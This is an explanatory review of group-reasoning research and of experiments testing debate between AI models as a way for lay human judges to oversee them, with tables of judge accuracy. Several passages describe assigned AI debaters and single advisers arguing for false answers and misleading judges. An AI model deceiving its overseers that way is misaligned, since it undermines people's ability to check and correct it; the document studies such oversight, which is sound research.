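The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale from intellective to judgmental (described in Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024, *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*). Intellective tasks have an answer that someone can prove within a system such as arithmetic or logic, while judgmental tasks, such as choosing the best painting, have no accepted proof.

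A task's place on the scale depends on its demonstrability, the degree to which someone who has found the correct answer can show it to be correct to someone who hasn't. Laughlin and a colleague, Alan Ellis, set out four conditions in 1986 for one correct member to persuade a group:

- The members share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, for checking answers.
- They have enough information to solve the problem.
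- The members who haven't solved it know enough to recognise a correct solution.
- The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

The last two conditions concern the people rather than the problem, so an answer can be demonstrable to one audience but not to another. Mathematicians can check a proof for themselves, but a juror who can't follow it has to take an expert's word.

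### The four cards

The Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, meets these conditions for most adults. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes a version with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

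Most people correctly choose the D, but they choose the 3 much more often than the 7. The right answer is the D and the 7. Only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule:

- **D** could have another number on the back, so you must check it.
- **F** can't break the rule, because the rule covers only cards with a D.
- **3** can't break the rule either. If the back is a D, the card obeys the rule, and if it is another letter, the rule doesn't apply.
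- **7** breaks the rule if there is a D on the back, so you must check it.

Someone who has worked this out can ask the others what it would mean if the 7 had a D on the back, and the others can answer for themselves without having to trust the speaker.

Groups solve the task much more often than people working alone. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% of participants solved it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% alone. Massolo and colleagues cite two later studies with smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that people, including specialists, expected discussion to help less than it does.

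In an experiment by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, described in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, the correct but counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. It spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### Arguments without a confident speaker

A group might also reach the right answer by following its most confident member, if people who are right tend to be surer of themselves. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) separated the effect of arguments from that of confidence. They had people solve a problem alone and then read a short printed argument by an earlier participant, with no voice, face or phrase to suggest how sure the writer was.

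The first experiment used three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Later experiments used a problem about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it depends on whether Linda is married.

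The table shows how many people changed their answers. The first column of results gives the correction rate and the second gives the reversal rate.

| What people read | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Marriage problem, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Marriage problem, one opposing argument picked at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |
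| Marriage problem, an argument for each side | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |

The readers in the last row are the most like a lay judge, because they read both sides and decided alone. Of those who started out wrong, 42% switched to the right answer after reading the arguments. Only five started out right, too few to estimate how often such readers abandon a right answer. But across all four rows nobody did so in 79 opportunities, so the true rate for people like these is probably below 5%.

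Confidence made little difference. In the second row, 42% of the more confident people who started with the wrong answer changed it, compared with 36% of the less confident, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Of the 65 people who switched, 62 could then explain the right answer, so most had understood the argument.

Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the wording alone was persuasive by changing the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. In this version the answer does depend on Linda, so the old argument for "yes" no longer works. Of 26 people who had answered correctly, only one switched after reading the old argument alongside an argument for the right answer. Readers were therefore sensitive to whether the argument was sound, unlike jurors in most of the experiments on expert witnesses.

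This is the best result for lay judges in the research described so far, but the conditions were favourable. The arguments for wrong answers came from people who had made an honest mistake, and a skilled liar might have written better ones. In the marriage problem, the researchers also counted people as right only if they could justify their answer. Such people are hard to fool on that problem, whereas a judge who only guessed the right answer may be much easier to mislead.

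Face-to-face discussion was more effective than a printed argument. When 87 students discussed the marriage problem in 22 groups, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups at least one member had already solved it, and all 11 adopted the right answer, even though in some of them the most confident member was wrong. Three other groups worked it out although every member had started with the same wrong answer.

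### When the right answer is hard to defend

In an experiment with ten-year-olds, the right answer didn't always win the discussion. The children had to work out the profit of a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, because the collector spends €140 and receives €160. Many children said €10, reasoning that the collector loses €10 by paying €80 for a stamp just sold for €70.

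Only 8 of the 13 groups with a member who had solved this problem adopted the right answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other problems. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who had solved it couldn't explain what was wrong with the tempting answer, so they found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. If so, an honest debater needs to be able to explain the opponent's mistake as well as give the right answer.

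Other studies have found a larger role for confidence. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident member was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted that member's answer. Trouche and colleagues reply that in some studies people choose from a list of answers, so a person can be right by luck without having an argument to offer.

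They have a similar reply to a study in which discussion made thirteen-year-olds worse at a physics problem about rotation. The children didn't yet have the concept of angular speed, so the wrong answer made more sense given what they knew. This is a fair defence of their reasoning, but it doesn't help a lay judge, who often lacks the concepts needed to tell which expert is right.

### Making arguments and judging them

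Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber think people reason much better in groups because reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they say people are "biased and lazy" when producing reasons but "much more objective and demanding" when evaluating other people's. Someone working alone finds a few reasons for a first guess and stops. In a group, the others reject weak reasons, and the speaker has to find better ones or give way. Mercier argues elsewhere that reasoning therefore works better when people disagree more.

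If this is right, people are good at the lay judge's task in a debate, which is to evaluate arguments without having to produce any. The debaters' bias also does some good, because each searches for points the other would overlook.

One objection is that people who argue to win reason badly. *Arrogance, Polarisation and Arguing to Win* claims that competitive motives make people overconfident and resistant to evidence against them, and that good group reasoning depends on the members' intellectual virtues. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* also limits the benefit of discussion to groups whose members disagree but share the same incentives, whereas opposed debaters have different incentives.

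*Collective Induction Without Cooperation* provides some evidence against this objection. It replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned as much as cooperative groups did. However, their winnings also gave them feedback, which a debate judge doesn't get. The judge has no case to defend, so the debaters' overconfidence should matter less than overconfidence among group members who must agree. It could still matter if it stops a debater from conceding a point.

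A more serious objection is that people also evaluate arguments in a biased way. Massolo and colleagues asked Argentinian students whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. In one example, the premises were that no writers are actresses and some actresses are famous women, and the conclusion was that some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is true in real life but doesn't follow. If the only writer in the world were a famous woman who didn't act, and some other famous women were actresses, both premises would be true and the conclusion false.

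Groups were better than individuals at recognising valid arguments, but worse at judging invalid ones with believable conclusions, averaging 0.99 correct out of 2 compared with 1.22 for individuals. The analysis overstated the evidence for this drop by counting each group's shared answers once for every member, and in a second study the drop was small enough to be due to chance. But neither study found that groups did better than individuals on these arguments.

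These problems have provable answers, so having a provable answer doesn't guarantee that the correct one will win. Massolo and colleagues suggest that people who believe a conclusion look for a way to make it fit the premises, and that a group of such people is even more likely to find one. Nobody in such a group has a reason to look for a counterexample, but an opponent in a debate does, and the judge could easily check a counterexample they would never have thought of.

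### Averaging the answers of several groups

Discussion can also help with questions that nobody present can settle. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment with an audience of 5,180 at an event in Buenos Aires. People wrote down estimates of eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute per question. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

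The analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. Averaging the answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the first guesses of all 1,400 people. On questions the groups hadn't discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced error by less than 3%, so answering twice doesn't explain the gain. Members of 20 other groups, tested in a laboratory, said they had mostly shared arguments rather than averaged their numbers.

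But a single group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first guesses. The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined at least three groups. Discussion made members of the same group agree more but pushed different groups further apart, and many of the groups' errors cancelled out in the average. This favours several separate panels over one large one. Carro and colleagues cite the research to support using panels of three or four people to judge AI debates.

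In one minute, a person can't prove how tall a tower is but can offer a reason that others can test against what they know. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, describes later experiments in which groups made better estimates when told to break the question into smaller ones. People who used this method alone didn't benefit as much. As in the discussion groups of deliberative polls, nobody in these experiments had a side to defend, so the experiments can't show what would happen if one member wanted the group to be wrong.

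### When discussion spreads an error

Lima is east of Miami, but most people think it is west, because Lima is on the west coast of South America and Miami is on the east coast of North America. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) asked forty pairs of students questions that most people get wrong, like whether Lima is west of Miami, and others that most people get right. Each student answered alone, then discussed each question with their partner and gave a joint answer.

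| Questions | Right alone | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Most people start right | 79% | 89% |
| Most people start wrong | 34% | 21% |

Discussion also made the pairs more confident in their wrong answers. When the students later answered alone again, they were right on only 26% of the misleading questions. In another experiment, pairs judging which of two irregular lines was longer showed the same pattern.

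Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a common stock of clues. If most clues point to the wrong answer, two people who pool them will find more reasons to favor it. The more confident member of the pair also tends to prevail, and on misleading questions that member is more often the one who is wrong.

If correction and reversal rates were the same for every question, discussion would favour groups that start with low accuracy. Koriat found the opposite, so the rates must have differed between easy and misleading questions. A correction rate measured on easy questions could therefore be much too high for misleading ones.

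*Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) seems to contradict Koriat, but both findings may hold because the studies made different comparisons. Burdea and Woon had groups judge by majority vote whether political and general statements were true. Groups that chatted before voting were more accurate than groups that didn't on statements people tended to get wrong, and less accurate on statements people tended to get right. Koriat compared pairs with individuals. When most people are wrong, a majority vote can be less accurate than one person, even without discussion. If five people each have a 34% chance of being right and vote independently, the majority is right only 22% of the time. Chatting could raise that to 30% and still leave the group less accurate than one person alone. The chats also let members share facts that others didn't know, which may have helped more with political claims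 than with geography.

### Checking the decisive step

Koriat limits the result to tasks without a demonstrable answer, and accepts that sound arguments can change minds when a task has one. The location of Lima is as much a matter of fact as the answer to the card puzzle, but without an atlas, a student who knew where Lima was had no way to prove it to the other student.

The experiments suggest that argument favours the truth when listeners can check the decisive step themselves, even if they couldn't have found the answer. Most people can't solve the card puzzle alone, but nearly anyone can see that a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. When listeners can't check the step, they rely on confidence, on what they already believe or on what most of the group thinks, any of which can favour a right or a wrong answer.

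The same condition may explain why questions about method helped mock jurors with a missing control group but not with an examiner's expectations. Jurors can't check for themselves how those expectations affect a test score. In the prime-counting example, the debaters' exchange reduces an enormous calculation to one number that the judge can test, but a dispute over whether prison reduces crime may never reach a step that a lay judge can check.

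## How well do people judge debates set up to test AI oversight?

Several teams testing debate as a way to supervise AI have given their debaters a long story that they can quote from but the judge can't read, whereas the students who disagreed about Lima had no source to quote. The stories come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. People tend to get many of these questions wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but right after reading it properly.

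### Short debates for readers in a hurry

In the earliest of these trials, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges with limited time to scan the story did no better when they also read the arguments.

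In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether judges would do better if they also saw the arguments rebutted. They hired ten professional writers to rebut the existing arguments, and paid a bonus when judges chose the writer's side. One story was about a talking spaceship that had trapped its passengers. The right answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

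Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each decision. They chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% of the time without them, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the figures were 64.7% with the arguments and rebuttals and 66.7% without.

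However, the judges who saw no arguments could still read the story and the same quotations the writers had picked out. Parrish and colleagues had already found that the quotations made readers more accurate. The two-round trial therefore tested whether arguing adds anything to the evidence, which is a harder test than those in most later trials.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as debaters and judges. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge then said how likely each answer was to be correct and either ended the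 debate or asked for another round.

Judges were right after 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser defended the right answer half the time. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who had read the whole story would score only about 92.5%, because a few questions were ambiguous or contained mistakes.

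The trial wasn't fully controlled. The team introduced consultancy four months after the debates began, so the two conditions had different mixes of people. The difference in results between the conditions would arise by chance about one time in 25, but that figure was calculated as if every session were independent, even though the same people and stories recurred.

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right after 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did and often repeated the same quotations. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human advisers defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. Debate can't improve much on consultancy when judges can already easily tell that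 a single adviser is lying.

The judges were also overconfident. They were trying to maximise a score that fell sharply for confident mistakes and slightly for each extra round. A judge who said "50–50" at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 after human debates. In the other three conditions it was between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than answering "50–50", even though judges were right at least 74% of the time.

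Michael and colleagues reviewed the roughly two dozen debates in which the judge was wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after one round or straight after changing sides, so the other debater never got to reply. The most common problem in mistaken consultancies, at 52%, was that the judge couldn't get a dishonest adviser to reveal the passage that would have settled the question.

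### AI debaters, and more persuasive ones

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. The judges were 21 paid annotators whom the researchers had trained and then selected from a group of 30 for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with each other.

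These judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single adviser. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but on a different set of questions. If someone who had read the story would score 92.5%, as Michael and colleagues estimated, debate closed 28 points of the 32.5-point gap between people who saw only the question and answers and people who had read the story. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers.

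Better debaters don't fully explain why this trial succeeded where the earlier one with GPT-4 failed. In a preliminary experiment, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues and didn't select the most persuasive arguments. Judges were still right after at least 86% of the debates in which they asked no questions. The instructions to the debaters, the fixed number of rounds or the choice of judges may have mattered more.

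The paper's title refers to a tournament between 20 versions of four AI models, judged by one of the four, GPT-4-Turbo. Versions that won more often gained more from defending the right answer, and the judge was more accurate when two copies of a persuasive model debated each other than when two copies of a weak one did. With a single adviser instead of two debaters, the judge was less accurate when the adviser was more persuasive. The debate results support Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the story is available to quote.

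There is less evidence for this effect in people. Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were two weaker models, but those debates used different questions. The judges were also about equally accurate with both weaker models, although AI judges had rated one far more persuasive than the other. People and AI judges seem to find different things persuasive, so a debater trained to persuade an AI judge may not have the same effect on a person. The models had also been trained to be honest and often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so a model less reluctant to lie might do it more convincingly.

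### Claims that people already have opinions about

People tend to have stronger feelings about COVID-19 than about events in a fictional story. Rahman and colleagues used claims about the pandemic, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 people and picked 68 as judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged several of 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played either the debaters or a single adviser, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions over three rounds. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after these discussions.

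| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven percentage points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise debate's final lead over the single adviser, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. These leads differ mainly because the adviser made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges better. That contrast could be due to chance, since the researchers' test of whether debate's advantage depended on people's views was inconclusive (p = 0.13). They also tried claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges.

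Judges with a single adviser could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still often misled them. When an adviser with the wrong answer contradicted judges who were already right, 51% gave up the right answer. When an adviser with the right answer contradicted judges who were wrong, 75% switched to it.

### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, with 507 people in five experiments. They wanted questions on which people had opinions but little knowledge, so they wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and pictures of black holes. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had paid for research into such flights and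 then dropped the idea as unworkable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. They had no hidden text to quote and could draw only on the model's existing knowledge. A debater defending a false statement also had to stick to a broader falsehood, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This may have made lying harder, because the opponent could bring up Concorde. Naming a false digit in advance had a similar effect in the experiment by Irving and colleagues.

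Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers had balanced the sample so that about half the debate judges began with a mistaken view of the overall subject. Those judges improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is too close to half in a sample this small to rule out guessing. Carro and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, which may be true.

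### Was it the debate?

The headline comparison has two weaknesses. First, the debate group started below 50%, ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Second, Carro and colleagues tested the change within each group but report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. Their figures imply that 53 of 92 people were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The changes in the two groups differ by 19 points, which chance would produce only about one time in 30, but that comparison is biased toward debate because of the unequal start.

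The correction and reversal rates avoid this problem. The counts below are calculated from the percentages both teams published. The break-even point is the starting accuracy at which corrections and reversals cancel out.

| Trial and format | Wrong, then right (c) | Right, then wrong (r) | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 77% |
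| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) | 48% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) | 75% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) | 60% |

In both trials, debate corrected no more people than the single adviser did, but it misled far fewer. The gap between 11% and 44% is much too large to be due to chance, even with so few people. An opponent seems to help human judges mainly by keeping them from being talked out of a right answer.

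We can put the rates into the accuracy identity to estimate how the groups might have finished if they had started with the same accuracy. If the debate judges had started at 51.3%, they would have finished at 0.513 × 0.89 + 0.487 × 0.35, or about 63%, compared with 48.8% for the consultancy judges. If the consultancy judges had started at 41.3%, they would have finished at about 47%, compared with 57.6% for the debate judges. Debate leads by 10 to 14 points in these two cases.

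If everyone in the debate group had answered by tossing a coin, the group would have gained about half as much as it did, but only 23 of the 92 changed their answer. If those 23 had switched regardless of whether their first answer was right, about 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 away from it, and the group would have gained four points instead of the actual 16.

The same study contains a better test than its headline result. In two other experiments, 232 people read debates and answered again before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one experiment, almost exactly what the rates in the table predict. Among the 105 people in the other, it rose only from 50.5% to 54.3%, well short of the prediction. Across all 324 debate judges in the study, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a correction rate of 35% and a reversal rate of 16%. A rise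 of that size in that many people is very unlikely to be due to chance, and unlike in the headline result, the judges didn't start far below 50%. The benefit looks real but modest, since the judges were still wrong about two times in five after reading the debates.

### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues tested whether panels would do better by sorting judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The latter was the best result for people in the study, but only two more groups were right than under simple majority voting.

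Voting helps less than a gain of nearly 20 points suggests. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right about 63% of the time. Voting also magnifies errors when most people are wrong, which lowers the starting figure and makes the rise look bigger. Voting helps more when individual judges are already good. In Khan and colleagues' debates, pooling confidence-weighted votes from up to six judges per question raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

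Discussing a debate after reading it didn't make people better at judging it. In one experiment, 127 people joined small online chats for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by about five points in both experiments.

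This result is disappointing compared with that of Salerno and colleagues, whose mock juries became better at telling a strong expert from a weak one with half an hour or less of discussion. This may be because jurors who had heard about a missing control group could explain to each other why it mattered, while strangers who have all read the same 600 words about nuclear fusion, and can't look anything up, have little to add. The strangers' chats were also much shorter than the juries' discussions.

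Judges' confidence still helped show which judgments to trust. In Carro and colleagues' data, counting only people who were at least 75% confident after a debate raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, the same cut-off gave 94% accuracy and kept 65% of the judgments. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for review. This is riskier with a single adviser. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but accuracy didn't improve.

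### When AI models judge the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, which they describe as weaker than the debater. The results were mixed.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
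| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were clearly more than chance. The paper's title contrasts people, who correct themselves through debate, with weaker AI models, which don't. But the larger models probably knew most of the answers from their training, and they started above the break-even point for human judges. If people had started at 85.3% and switched at the rates in this study, they would have fallen to between 77% and 82%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79.0%. The comparison is rough, because people who knew that much would probably be harder to mislead, but starting accuracy could explain a good part of the contrast.

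Starting accuracy can't explain all of the difference between models. GPT-5.2 started at about the same level as Claude Sonnet 4 and improved, because it abandoned only about 1% of its right answers and corrected 43% of its wrong ones. The three small models had a cruder problem, a strong preference for whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

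To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false view of each subject. Claude Sonnet 4 then moved further towards whichever view it had been given, while Gemini 2.5 Pro overcame some of the false ones, going from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. A model that stayed wrong may only have been following instructions.

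Panels of AI judges with assigned views didn't do much better. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion helped panels of seven that mixed models and personas, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The trials with human judges gave very different results. Where people answered both before and after, the starting figure is in brackets.

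| Trial | Debaters | Judges | Questions | Accuracy with debate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | People | People with limited time to read | Stories | No improvement | Same reading time, no arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Professional writers | 16 freelancers with limited time to read | Stories | 72% | Story and quotations, no arguments: 75% |
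| Michael and colleagues | People, mostly student debaters | Drawn from the same 19 people | Hidden stories | 84% | Single adviser: 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Drawn from the same 19 people | Hidden stories | 78% | Single adviser: 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 trained annotators | Hidden stories | 88% | Single adviser: 78%; no help: 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views | COVID-19 claims | 70% (63%) | Single adviser: 60% (61%) |
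| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 members of the public, in two groups | Science and technology | 58% (41%) | Single adviser: 49% (51%) |

Accuracy was highest where debaters could quote from a hidden text, which is also where Kenton and colleagues' AI judges mainly gained from debate. A judge can rely on a genuine quotation without trusting the debater who chose it. Khan and colleagues warn that without quotations, a liar could invent a different story and the judge couldn't detect it. Their AI judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with arguments and quotations together, and most accurate with quotations alone. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mainly on the quotations.

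So judges may benefit mostly from the evidence and little from the arguing, which would fit the finding that arguments didn't help judges who already had the quotations. But somebody has to choose which 3% or 4% of the story to show, and an opponent is useful for that. With a single dishonest adviser, judges mostly failed because the decisive passage never came up.

Debate length is a less convincing explanation. Parrish and colleagues' debates had only one or two rounds, and judges in Michael and colleagues' trial made some of their mistakes by ending debates too soon. But the GPT-4 debates in that trial averaged 3.8 rounds and still gave no advantage over a single adviser. Adding a round of rebuttals to the one-round format made almost no difference, and Khan and colleagues' AI judge did best after one or two rounds. Another round helps only if the honest debater uses it well. When Khan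 and colleagues' human judges got a debate wrong, the honest side had chosen poor quotations in 67% of cases and hadn't properly answered its opponent in 26%.

Starting accuracy probably matters more. The readers who did not benefit from two rounds of argument were already right about 75% of the time. That is roughly the break-even point in the trials by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, so debate would not have helped these readers at the rates in those trials either. The rates must vary with the task, because debate could not have raised accuracy from 60% to 88% on hidden stories if the rates had been the same.

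The choice of comparison explains much of the rest. In four of the five comparisons in the table, judges were 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, even though accuracy with debate ranged from 58% to 88%. The exception was the comparison with GPT-4, which couldn't lie well as an adviser. Irving and Askell had hoped for relative findings like this. It is encouraging that debate's advantage held for questions about fictional spaceships, face masks and fusion reactors, but the adviser in these experiments was wrong half the time.

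In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right 84% of the time when a single adviser had the right answer and 37% of the time when the adviser had the wrong one, compared with 70% after a debate. If those rates stayed the same however reliable the adviser was, an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would leave judges more accurate than a debate would. Adding an opponent to a model that is usually right could therefore lower judges' overall accuracy, while nearly doubling their chance of noticing when the model is wrong.

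## What leads lay judges away from the evidence, and what helps?

In the trials of AI debate, judges who had heard both sides still chose the wrong answer 12% to 42% of the time. Debaters caused some of these mistakes and judges caused others. Voudouris and colleagues list "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. A judge's existing beliefs and the way debaters present their cases are two likely sources of such judgement.

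### Prior belief and the quality of an argument

The psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann tested whether people can rate an argument's quality separately from its conclusion. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes their three experiments, published in the journal Cognition. American participants said how much they believed political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and rated short arguments for or against them. The good arguments gave statistics or explained a cause, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with an argument affected its rating roughly three times as much as its quality did. The result was the same when people rated the arguments before stating their beliefs.

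The third experiment included muddled arguments whose evidence pointed both ways. The researchers arranged essentially the same sentences into two versions with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning participants rated the version with the left-leaning conclusion higher, and right-leaning participants preferred the other, so they can hardly have been rating the evidence.

The figure of three depends on how weak the bad arguments were. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 152 Americans rated 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Ratings differed by up to 1.95 points between people at opposite extremes of belief. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority and 0.79 points higher than inconsistent arguments, so the largest effect of belief was only about a third bigger than the largest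 effect of quality.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a judge's existing belief could disadvantage an honest debater. A judge who is certain of the wrong answer would rate an appeal to authority for that answer half a point higher than a good argument against it (1.95 − 1.45). A judge one step less certain, on a seven-point scale of belief, would narrowly prefer the good argument. If the dishonest debater instead made an inconsistent argument, only judges who are neutral or one step from neutral would prefer the good argument. These estimates assume that people would give the same ratings if they saw both arguments, but each participant saw only one argument on each topic.

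In these results, argument quality made about as much difference to readers who rejected a conclusion as to readers who accepted it, so even a judge who rejects the conclusion still rates a better argument higher. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) analysed ratings of this kind by another method and found that people were better at telling good arguments from bad when they held strong beliefs. The two methods give different results, and the researchers say it isn't clear which is more appropriate. Marking down an argument for its conclusion isn't always a mistake, because someone with excellent grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect a flaw in any argument against it, even before finding one.

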